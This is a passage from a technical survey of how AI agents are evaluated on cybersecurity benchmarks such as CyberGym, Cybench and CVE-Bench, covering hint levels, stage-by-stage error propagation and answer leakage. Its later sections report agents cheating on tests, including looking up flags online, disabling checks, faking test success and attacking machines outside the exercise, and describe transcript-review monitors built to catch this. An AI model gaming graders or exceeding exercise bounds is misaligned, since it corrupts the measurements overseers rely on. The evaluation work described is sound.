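On the web applications, hints about locations nearly doubled the average score, while hints about the types of vulnerability added only about one point. On the networks, hints about the layout didn't help, but hints about the specific weaknesses added about nine points.

The web result suggests that agents mostly struggle to find the vulnerable pages. GPT-5.5's other results fit this, because it found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the starting page and only 11% of those that were six away. We can try to estimate how many it located unaided. Let f be the share of vulnerabilities it locates at Level 0, and e the share of those that it then exploits. The Level 0 score is

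S₀ = f × e.

If e equaled the Level 1 score, S₁, then f would be S₀/S₁ = 16.1/32.1, or about one half. But e probably differs from S₁. The pages an agent finds by itself may be easier to exploit, which would make e larger than S₁ and f smaller than one half. On the other hand, an agent given the locations can use all 150 steps for exploitation, which raises S₁ and makes this estimate of f too low.

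The Level 1 hint lists the vulnerabilities one by one, so the agent knows how many there are and which ones count, as well as where they are. At Level 0, an agent can lose time on a real flaw that isn't on the list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI workflows, but this didn't add to its main score.

For the networks, the Level 2 hint includes both which machines are vulnerable and what their flaws are. On the web applications, these two kinds of help come at separate levels. A typical network has about 20 machines, with only three to six on the intended attack path, and the layout shows how they connect but not which are vulnerable. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. The nine-point gain from Level 2 could therefore come from knowing where to attack, how to attack, or both.

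Small differences in the table are not reliable. GPT-5.5's average web score over three attempts rose slightly with the additional hint at Level 2, even though its score in a single attempt fell from 36.4% at Level 1 to 31.8%. For the networks, each single-attempt score is a multiple of 1/41, so one more success adds 2.4 points.

### CyberGym's levels and its latest scores

AgentCyberRange took the idea of levels from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). CyberGym has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and the agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. At Level 0, the agent receives only the vulnerable code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the repair.

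With GPT-4.1, an agent succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1, and more information raised its score further. These differences are harder to interpret than those in AgentCyberRange because one description can contain the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. The Level 0 figure also understates how well the agent finds flaws in general, because a crash from a different flaw doesn't count if it also occurs in the repaired version.

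Almost all recent scores are for Level 1, and they have risen quickly. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, puts Anthropic's Mythos model at 83.1% in April 2026 and notes that several companies have since reported more than 90%.

Part of the spread among the top scores comes from the scoring rule. In August, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reported three scores for the same Microsoft system, which combines many specialised agents.

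| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program, through any flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers the listed flaw | 90.4% |
| The one input the agent finally chooses triggers the listed flaw | 86.3% |

The first rule gives credit for finding something, even if the description didn't ask for it. The last one also tests whether the agent can tell which of its inputs is right. A comparison between companies is meaningless if one uses the first rule and another the last. depthfirst adds that some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between the description, the repair and the reference answer, so the difference between 90% and 95% may have little to do with ability.

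When so few failures remain, it's more useful to look at where they happen. An earlier version of the same system passed 96.5% of tasks under the first rule and missed 52, which Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) sorts by stage. The system didn't identify the intended flaw in eight tasks, found it but rejected it as a false alarm in ten, and couldn't write an input that proved the flaw was real in 34. This breakdown shows that proof was the main problem, which the developers couldn't have learned from the pass rate alone.

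A run can fail at one stage because of a problem in an earlier one. In one of the ten rejected cases, the first stage found the right flaw but described it only as a possible risk, so the next stage couldn't confirm it. GPT-5.5 later described the same flaw and gave the exact line of code. With newer models, the system solved 19 of the 52 tasks, which Microsoft attributes mainly to more precise findings at the start. Some of those 19 might also have succeeded on a second attempt with the old models.

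Scores on Level 1 are now close to the ceiling, but they are much weaker evidence of how well agents find flaws without a description. CyberGym-E2E, from the same research group, tests that harder task.

### Cybench and its guided questions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used a related method on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. Most of the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time. To measure partial progress, the paper divided each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. In one task, the agent has to say which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, what is wrong in that file, what kind of input gets past the check, and finally what the flag is.

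This gives three scores. The unguided score is the share of flags the agent finds without the questions, the guided score is the share it finds with them, and the subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
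| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The model with the highest subtask score, o1-preview, found only four flags out of 40, with or without guidance. Its partial credit showed that it understood parts of many tasks, but it couldn't use that understanding to find more flags.

The subtasks are both checkpoints and hints, so it is difficult to tell how much of a score reflects the agent's own progress. In the task above, the third question names the file that was the answer to the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and then answered the remaining three correctly, including the one about the flag. Because the third question gave it a fact it had failed to find, its score of 4 out of 5 doesn't measure unaided progress.

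The guided agents were also allowed more steps. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, whereas a guided agent had up to five for each question, or 25 for a task with five questions. Llama's improvement could be due to the questions, the additional steps or both. Claude's fall from 17.5% to 15.0% is a difference of only one task, too small to show that guidance hurt its performance.

Cybench no longer separates the strongest models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that Anthropic described the benchmark as "saturated" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with pass rates near 100%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, includes neither Cybench nor CyberGym in its cybersecurity results. It reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark, and 39.0% on a version of the benchmark that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the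 previous three months.

### When a hint changes the plan

A hint can give an agent a missing fact, but it can also change what the agent decides to do. The difference in score between two hint levels may therefore reflect a new plan as well as how much the agent needed the fact.

In the CTI-REALM ablation, removing the threat reports improved all five models' scores for identifying the attackers' techniques by 0.05 to 0.17, even though the reports contained useful facts. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that the agents searched the technique catalogue more often when they had no reports. With the reports, the agents seem to have relied on what they had read.

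Something similar may have happened to Claude Opus 4.7 on the company networks. When it received the layout, its success rate fell from 15.0% to 10.6%, its average cost fell by half and its average time fell by about a quarter. Perhaps the layout made it give up sooner, or led it to a plan that ran out of options. The differences may instead reflect which runs were counted. Liu and colleagues left out 12 network runs in which the model refused to continue, so the averages with and without the layout may cover different mixtures of networks.

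Guided questions can impose a plan more directly. They follow the route that the benchmark's designers had in mind, so an agent about to try another valid route has to spend its steps on theirs instead. This matters less for a weak agent with no plan of its own, which could be one reason guidance helped some models in Cybench and not others, though the results cover too few tasks to confirm or rule this out.

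Evaluators can look for such changes by comparing the agents' actions at each level as well as their scores. If agents with a hint take the same kinds of steps but succeed more often, the hint probably supplied a missing fact. If they use different tools, visit different machines or stop much earlier, the difference in scores reflects more than the value of that fact.

Even an explanation of the scoring can act as a hint. In the network tasks, agents at every level read in the prompt that basic access to many machines usually earned more points than full control of one. That is sensible advice for collecting partial credit, but an intruder who wants a particular database might do better to concentrate on the few machines that lead to it.

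## How errors carry from one stage to the next

Hints and stage tests show where an agent benefits from help, but people who use agents usually want to know how often one completes every stage unaided. Multiplying the stage scores gives a reliable estimate only if success at one stage is independent of success at the next, which is rarely true of agents.

### Multiplying the stages

Let S₁ be the event that an agent succeeds at stage 1, S₂ the event that it succeeds at stage 2, and so on. The probability of S₂ given S₁ is defined as P(S₁ and S₂) / P(S₁), so

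P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁).

Repeating this step for n stages gives

P(all n stages) = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁) · P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) · … · P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

This product equals the end-to-end success rate when the task requires every stage. Each factor is the success rate at one stage among the runs that passed all earlier stages. A unit-level test instead measures the success rate when evaluators supply correct inputs for every target, including targets where the agent would have failed earlier.

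If the stages are independent, the conditions drop out and the stage scores can simply be multiplied. An agent that succeeds at each of six independent stages 90% of the time completes the whole task only about half the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

To complete 90% of whole tasks, an agent would need a success rate of about 98.3% at each stage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that even with a 99% success rate per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. They treat this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one step affects the next.

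### When a second attempt helps

Suppose the agent can try each of the six stages twice. If the attempts are independent, it fails a stage only when both attempts fail, so its success rate per stage rises from 0.90 to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Its end-to-end success rate then rises from 53% to 94%. This assumes the agent notices the failure, the first attempt did no lasting damage, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

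The last assumption failed badly when Shi and colleagues tested retries on CyberGym-E2E, their benchmark for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.1% of the tasks. The team then gave it a fresh run at each failed task, with a summary of the earlier attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. The second run succeeded on only about 11% of these tasks, raising the total to 41.2%. If the second attempt had been independent of the first, it would have succeeded on about 34% of them and raised the total to 57%.

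The failed tasks were presumably harder than average, so a lower success rate on the second run isn't surprising. Shi and colleagues add that without guidance, agents tend to repeat their mistakes, and nearly all tasks that fail once fail again. A retry is more likely to fix a chance error, such as a mistyped command, than a misunderstanding of the program.

### Easy and hard targets

Stage outcomes are also correlated because some targets are harder than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at every stage on the easy half of the targets, and at each stage 80% of the time on the hard half. Its average for each stage is 90%, which would give an end-to-end rate of 53% (0.9⁶) if the stages were independent. But it completes all six stages on every easy target and on 26% (0.8⁶) of the hard ones, so its end-to-end rate is 63%.

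In this example, the conditional success rate rises from 90% at stage 1 to 95% at stage 6, although the agent doesn't improve. Runs on hard targets fail more often, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy ones. When targets differ in this way, multiplying the stages' average success rates across all targets underestimates the overall success rate, even if the stages are independent on each individual target.

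There is some evidence of a similar pattern in longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), withdrew his earlier suggestion that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the model Hamilton used, the success rate on a task of length t can be written as

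P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ),

where T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant risk of failure corresponds to k = 1, but the estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. For a task twice as long as T, this gives a success rate of about 35%, compared with 25% under constant risk. For a task one tenth as long as T, it gives 84% instead of 93%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, although it isn't the only possible explanation.

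A more direct test comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which covers software services rather than security. It gave 19 models tasks in simulated web services, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. Multiplying the pass rates for single subtasks predicted the pass rate for chains of two almost exactly. For chains of 20, the same method predicted 41.4%, but the actual pass rate was 74.4%.

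Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. First, a model that handles the early parts of a simulated service well tends to handle the later parts well too, so failures cluster. Two of the nine services in this comparison accounted for 167 of the 169 runs in which the agent did all the required work but submitted a faulty final answer. Second, the scoring checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps it depends on. Successful runs made a median of 14 tool calls for 20 subtasks, so the prediction of 41.4% probably included steps that the agents didn't need to do. The gap therefore overstates how strongly the agents' abilities at different steps are correlated.

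### Mistakes that stay in the record

Dependence between stages can also make the result worse than multiplication predicts. If an agent misreads a server's version number during reconnaissance, it may spend the rest of the run attacking a flaw that the owner has already fixed, even though each later command might be reasonable for the version it wrongly identified.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls it self-conditioning when a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues describe its central experiment, in which the researchers gave the model the plan and the knowledge it needed, then inserted wrong answers into its history. Accuracy on later steps fell, and harder tasks can't explain the drop because the researchers chose where to put the errors. From a separate manual review of agents' failures, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* estimates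 that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also studied how errors develop in real transcripts by having a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems on general tasks. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contained only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice and correct such errors in runs that succeed.

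The delay between an error and its visible effect makes failed attacks harder to diagnose. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) divides exploitation into five phases, from finding the target to verifying the result, and assigns each failed run to the phase where progress broke down. This is more informative than a single failure count, but a run that stops while triggering an exploit may have gone wrong two phases earlier.

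A simple probability model by Wang and colleagues, which uses illustrative rather than measured values, shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% survive, even though new errors appear at the same rate.

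Information can also get lost between stages when no stage has produced an error. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) found that some older penetration-testing systems didn't pass their reconnaissance results to the component that chose the exploit. It reports that structured messages between components raised the share of subtasks completed by 12 to 16 percentage points. The size of this gain is doubtful because, for each of the three systems, the starting score and the gains from five separate improvements add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if the team had measured each gain independently.

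### Seventy targets and two stages

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested web penetration-testing agents in two stages, with and without added knowledge. The team built 70 isolated targets from public collections of deliberately vulnerable software. Twenty-seven had injection flaws, where a program treats outside input as part of a command, and the rest had flaws such as weak access control and unsafe handling of files or stored data. The team rebuilt each target before every test so that nothing remained from an earlier attack.

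In the reconnaissance stage, the agent had to examine the target and name the correct CVE. If it failed, the evaluators stopped it, added the correct CVE identifier to its prompt and let it continue to the exploitation stage. They used this ground-truth injection only for agents that failed, whereas PentestEval supplied correct inputs to every model.

Yu and colleagues report two measures:

targeted vulnerability recall = targets correctly identified / all targets

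functional success rate = targets successfully exploited / targets that entered the exploitation stage

Because injection let every run continue, both measures have the same denominator. The functional success rate is the share of all targets that the agent exploited once it had the right identifier, whether it found the identifier itself or received it. It is neither the end-to-end success rate nor the P(S₂ | S₁) in the formula above.

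The team first tested two agents, Hexstrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, on all 70 targets with two models. They then compared five agents on 50 of the targets, all using Gemini 3 Pro. Hexstrike-AI splits the work among components with separate records, while CyberStrikeAI keeps everything in one shared record. RedAmon and Decepticon organise several agents in a graph, and NeuroSploit follows a more rigid attack tree.

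Each agent worked with and without what the team called a Verified Empirical Knowledge Base. The table gives the number of targets out of 50.

| Agent | Identified, without knowledge base | Identified, with | Exploited, without knowledge base | Exploited, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 27 | 45 | 33 | 45 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 29 | 43 | 29 | 40 |
| RedAmon | 28 | 43 | 29 | 37 |
| Decepticon | 24 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
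| NeuroSploit | 26 | 42 | 27 | 31 |
| All five (of 250) | 134 | 217 | 142 | 188 |

The added knowledge raised Hexstrike-AI's identification from 54% to 90% and its exploitation from 66% to 90%. Across the five agents, identification rose by 33 points and exploitation by 18.

Without the knowledge base, the five agents had similar success rates at reconnaissance and exploitation, identifying 54% of the targets and exploiting 57%. With it, they identified 87% and exploited 75%, so exploitation became the weaker stage. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents are much better at exploitation than at reconnaissance, but they compare the 90% exploitation rate of the best agent with the knowledge base to the roughly 50% identification rate of agents without it.

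Better identification doesn't necessarily lead to more successful exploits. On the 70 targets, with the knowledge base, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 in CyberStrikeAI raised identifications from 59 to 61 but lowered successful exploits from 54 to 45. Yu and colleagues suggest that error messages from failed attempts distracted GPT-5 because CyberStrikeAI keeps them in its shared record. If so, errors can also carry forward through that record. Hexstrike-AI, which keeps separate records, lost only three exploits after the same change of model, but the two systems differ in other respects, and the team didn't test Hexstrike-AI with merged records.

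### How many runs passed both stages

The paper doesn't report how many runs passed both stages, but its counts allow an estimate. Yu and colleagues mention 51 cases without the knowledge base in which an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it after injection. They don't explicitly say which experiment these cases come from, but they mention them when discussing the five-agent comparison, so the estimate below assumes that the cases come from those 250 runs.

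| Without the knowledge base | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the CVE | 91 | 43 | 134 |
| Evaluators supplied the CVE | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| Total | 142 | 108 | 250 |

Subtracting 51 from the 142 successful exploits leaves 91 runs, or 36.4%, that passed both stages. Under independence, the expected share is

(134/250) × (142/250) ≈ 0.304,

or 30.4%. Agents exploited 68% of the targets they had identified themselves and only 44% of those for which they needed the identifier. If the 51 cases belong to the 70-target experiment instead, the same method gives 35.7% against 28.1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption.

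Differences between the agents don't explain this, since multiplying the two rates for each agent and then averaging gives 30.6%, hardly more than the pooled figure. More likely, some targets were easier at both stages, perhaps because their vulnerabilities are better known. An agent that identified the flaw itself may also have learned useful details about the target that an agent given only a CVE number would lack. The counts are not enough to distinguish these two explanations. They also come from five agents on the same 50 targets, so they provide less information than 250 unrelated runs would.

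Injection revealed ability that would otherwise have been hidden, since those 51 runs make up more than a third of all successful exploits. But the success rate of an uninterrupted attack could differ from 36.4%, because an agent could exploit a flaw without knowing its catalogue number, and this experiment would count its reconnaissance as a failure.

The paper doesn't report how many runs with the knowledge base passed both stages, but the totals for each stage limit the possible range. If an agent identifies *a* of 50 targets and exploits *b*, the number that pass both stages is at least *a* + *b* − 50 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. For Hexstrike-AI, that is between 40 and 45. Across all five agents, it is between 155 and 188 of 250 runs, or 62% to 75%. Even the minimum is far above 36.4%, so the knowledge base clearly helped agents get through both stages.

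### What the knowledge base contained

It is less clear that this result applies to documentation. The knowledge base contained templates for demonstrating known vulnerabilities, and the benchmark consisted of known vulnerabilities. Like the worked patterns in the CodeQL study, a template gives the agent more than a manual would. Here, it provides much of a working attack. Yu and colleagues prepared this material together with the targets, so the comparison is closer to a test of answer leakage than of documentation retrieval.

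The large gain in identification has a similar explanation. The knowledge base let agents match a target's visible features and version information against known vulnerabilities, which is a natural way to identify a CVE. A company could build a similar knowledge base of old flaws in common software, and its defenders might find it very useful, but it wouldn't include flaws that nobody had reported.

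Yu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on existing templates. For unknown flaws, they propose that evaluators supply only the vulnerable page, the parameter and the general type of weakness, so the agent has to work out the attack itself. Testing agents with the tool manuals but without the templates would also be useful. The experiment didn't include this condition, so it can't show how much of the gain ordinary documentation would provide.

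### Finding, triggering and repairing a flaw

CyberGym-E2E shows how errors carry over in a different kind of work, on real C and C++ projects. In its end-to-end version, where the agent starts without a description of the flaw, Shi and colleagues check the results in order:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The agent's repair prevents that crash.
3. The repaired program still passes the developers' tests.
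4. The repair also stops the crash caused by the original researchers' input.

A run succeeds if it passes the first three checks. The fourth check shows whether the agent repaired the flaw the evaluators had in mind. The patch-only version, listed as "Repair only" in the table below, starts from the original crashing input.

The benchmark doesn't measure discovery separately from reproduction. An agent that produces no crash may have found no flaw, or may have found one it couldn't trigger. In some cases, Shi and colleagues saw agents locate the vulnerable code but fail to trace how an input would reach it. The original CyberGym gives agents a description of the flaw and tests whether they can reproduce it, but it uses a different set of tasks.

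The table gives results as percentages. The last four models worked on an earlier version with 615 tasks, and the others on the full set of 920. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and $10 unless the table lists a different one.

| Model | Repair only | Crash produced | Crash produced and repaired | Share of crashes repaired | Intended flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 97 | 22.2 |
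| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 94 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 92 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 95 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 76 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 69 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 77 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 59 | 3.4 |

The fifth column divides the fourth by the third to estimate P(repair | crash). For GPT-5.4, this is 65.9/67.9, or 97%. Better repair could therefore add only two points to its end-to-end score, while better discovery and reproduction could add much more. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at repair alone but had a slightly lower end-to-end score because it produced fewer crashes.

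For the models tested on 920 tasks, multiplying the success rates of the separate stages underestimates how often they complete the whole task. GPT-5.4 wrote a crashing input in 67.9% of tasks and succeeded in 87.1% when tested on repair alone. The product is 59%, but it completed 66% of the tasks. Some projects may be easier at every stage, and an agent that has written a crashing input already knows something about the faulty code. The agent can also run a program to check that its input works before it moves on. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an agent could be completely confident in the wrong CVE, and it could have carried that error into the next stage if the evaluators had not corrected it.

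In whole tasks, the agents often repaired a different flaw from the one in the repair-only version, which complicates the comparison. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful repairs also fixed the intended flaw. The instructions didn't say which flaw to look for, so the other repairs are legitimate successes, but the flaws they fixed may have been easier to repair. This could partly explain the higher repair rate in whole tasks.

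Three of the four older models did worse at repairing their own crashes than at repair tested alone, although the difference for Gemini 3 Pro was tiny. This may be because the agents spent most of their budget finding the flaw. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached the cost limit, and without that limit its end-to-end score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest shortfall in repair, and raising its budget from $5 to $10 added only 0.2 points to its end-to-end score. The newer Opus 4.6 produced far more crashes without a cost limit but repaired about the same share of them, so the budget seems to matter mostly for discovery and reproduction, at least for that model.

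These models all have successors, so the scores illustrate how the stages interact, not what current agents can do. In the table, the gap between repair alone and the whole task already shrinks from 63 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that promotes the benchmark, also reports that the newest models are closing this gap quickly.

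### The work that a benchmark does for the agent

Repair-only scores are high on other benchmarks too, but the difficult work of finding the flaw has already been done for the agent. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) concerns a benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. It notes that GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repair when told which mechanism was broken. The benchmark's creators concluded that most of the difficulty in the repair task came from finding the flaw.

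A high repair score may also overstate the quality of the repairs. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in SEC-bench, another collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities. But SEC-bench tests each repair with a single crashing input, so a patch might pass by stopping that crash, even if it leaves the flaw in place or breaks a normal function. The agent might also pass by remembering the public fix. CyberGym-E2E runs the developers' tests as well, but Shi and colleagues still found a few repairs that added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying defect.

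Most benchmarks also give the agent a working copy of the vulnerable software. In practice, someone often has to find the right version, install its dependencies and configure it first, which adds another factor to the product. *ReproBench* (2026) includes this work by giving agents only a CVE identifier. Its agents reproduced the real vulnerability for 5.3% of the combinations of CVE and model. In 45.3% of the runs, the agent built a simulation of the vulnerability instead. An evaluator who checked only whether the final demonstration worked could have counted some of those runs as successes.

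## Answer leakage and access to live systems

Many security benchmarks use vulnerabilities whose explanations and fixes are already public. This gives evaluators a reliable reference answer, but an agent with web search may find it too. Removing search makes the test less realistic, because practitioners look things up all the time.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards institute NIST, describes how agents used the internet in CAISI's own tests. Some used it mostly to install software packages, and sometimes to read documentation or short guides to a programming language. Others used it to look up the solution.

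### From a manual to a published solution

The material an agent might find can be ordered by how much of the answer it contains. An API reference only explains what each call does. A general example shows working code for a similar problem on a different target. A vulnerability notice identifies the flaw in the target product and usually lists the affected versions. A published solution is an exploit, repair or walkthrough for the exact task.

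What a practitioner would have depends on the job.

| Task | API reference | General example | Notice or report | Published solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repairing a newly reported flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing a company for known CVEs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Writing a detection rule from a new threat report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
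| Solving a puzzle during a competition | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |

The same document can therefore be ordinary reference material in one test and answer leakage in another. A penetration tester who finds an old CVE on a client's server would normally use a public exploit if one exists. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can write exploits has to forbid the use of public ones, even though this makes the test stricter than the real job.

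CAISI changed the rules on what agents may look up in its private version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark of real web vulnerabilities. The old instructions limited agents to the information and files provided. The new ones allow agents to download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

The worked patterns in the CodeQL study and the knowledge base in the two-stage experiment on 70 targets fall between general examples and published solutions.

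### CAISI's search for cheating

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. The paper describes two types. In solution contamination, an agent solves a task using information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. Neither definition requires the agent to break a stated rule, because CAISI is concerned with whether the score is still a valid measurement.

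*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched for cheating in transcripts of tests it had already run for other purposes. Three language models reviewed each transcript. Each model received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a success.

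| Benchmark | What the agent did | Type | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (ordinary software bugs) | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Caused the required damage without using the listed flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

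These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages over many models, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful cases involving GPT-5, one involving o3, and none involving the nine other models it names. The number of attempts per task varied. Three cases would be 7.5% of GPT-5's runs if it had tried each of the 40 tasks once, or 1.5% if it had tried each five times. Either figure could change GPT-5's position in a close ranking.

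Answers can still leak when agents are offline. Agents also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach. In another case, Claude Opus 4 looked through a project's version history and saw changes made after the bug it was supposed to fix, but not the fix itself.

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of flag guessing guessed an answer on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports attempts by every model AISI examined in July 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This figure isn't comparable with CAISI's because it includes failed attempts and a wider range of forbidden actions, such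 as attacking a machine outside the exercise. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

### What a recorded success means

One CVE-Bench task shows the most frequent problem in CAISI's data, which did not involve search. The agent had to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but GPT-4o overloaded the server with data instead. The server went down, which would have been a real problem for its owner, but the result was not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw.

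Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, separate two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. Let C mean that the agent demonstrates the required capability, D that it completes the task, and R that the scoring software records a success. Then

task validity: D if and only if C

outcome validity: R if and only if D.

A recorded success is good evidence of the capability only when both task validity and outcome validity hold. When an agent copies a published exploit, it completes the task and the software correctly records a success, so outcome validity holds but task validity fails. Better scoring of the final result therefore can't solve answer leakage.

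One of the two main fixes to CVE-Bench concerned task validity. In three tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grading software checked only whether the server had received a request. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding on a task that seemed too complex for it. The agent was contacting the server directly, not through the application. After the team restricted the server to traffic from the web application, success rates fell by up to 10%.

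The other repair addressed outcome validity in nine tasks on SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The agent was supposed to extract data by measuring delays in the database's responses. The scoring software checked the database's log for a delay command, but the command could appear there without running. The new version requires the agent to extract data from a specific column. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

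Zhu and colleagues don't say whether these drops are percentage points or relative changes, so readers can't use them to correct older scores. But the drops are large enough to make comparing results from the old and new versions meaningless.

Smaller repairs with similar aims fixed two tasks in which the old software counted a failed login as a success, and another in which an agent could open the administrator's page without a password. The benchmark also now generates its secret strings when a test starts, because fixed strings could have ended up in a model's training data and let the model answer without searching.

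### Controlling what the agent can find

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In security tests, agents can install packages and visit a list of approved sites. This preserves most legitimate uses of the internet, but the sites can change between runs, and packages can also leak answers. In CAISI's SWE-bench tests, o3 installed the latest version of a library and read the repaired code. A security test that requires agents to repair an open-source package would have the same problem unless evaluators also blocked newer versions.

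A test that uses a frozen document collection is easier to repeat because every agent searches the same text. Evaluators can also check the collection for solutions beforehand and publish it with the results. But someone has to choose the documents, and a collection of 500 relevant pages is much easier to search than the web, where good pages are mixed with outdated and mistaken ones. The collection also goes out of date, so after two years it might test whether an agent can use a version of a scanner that is no longer in use.

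Evaluators can instead exclude everything published after a cutoff date, such as the day before a flaw became public. This recreates what a defender could have known at the time. But dates on web pages are unreliable, because an author can add the solution to an old page without changing its date. The cutoff must also cover package collections and version histories. It doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so each new model may require newer tasks.

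### Tasks that nobody has solved before

Evaluators can avoid published solutions by writing new tasks. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with five AI agents, one each to research a type of weakness, design a program in which it could plausibly occur, plan the tests, build the program with the flaws planted in it, and review the result. An agent under test could look up how the weakness works, but it would find no published repair for that program.

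Each program P comes with functional tests F and security tests S. A test suite has the value 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Before and after a successful repair, the values should be

before: F(P) = 1, S(P) = 0

after: F(P′) = 1, S(P′) = 1,

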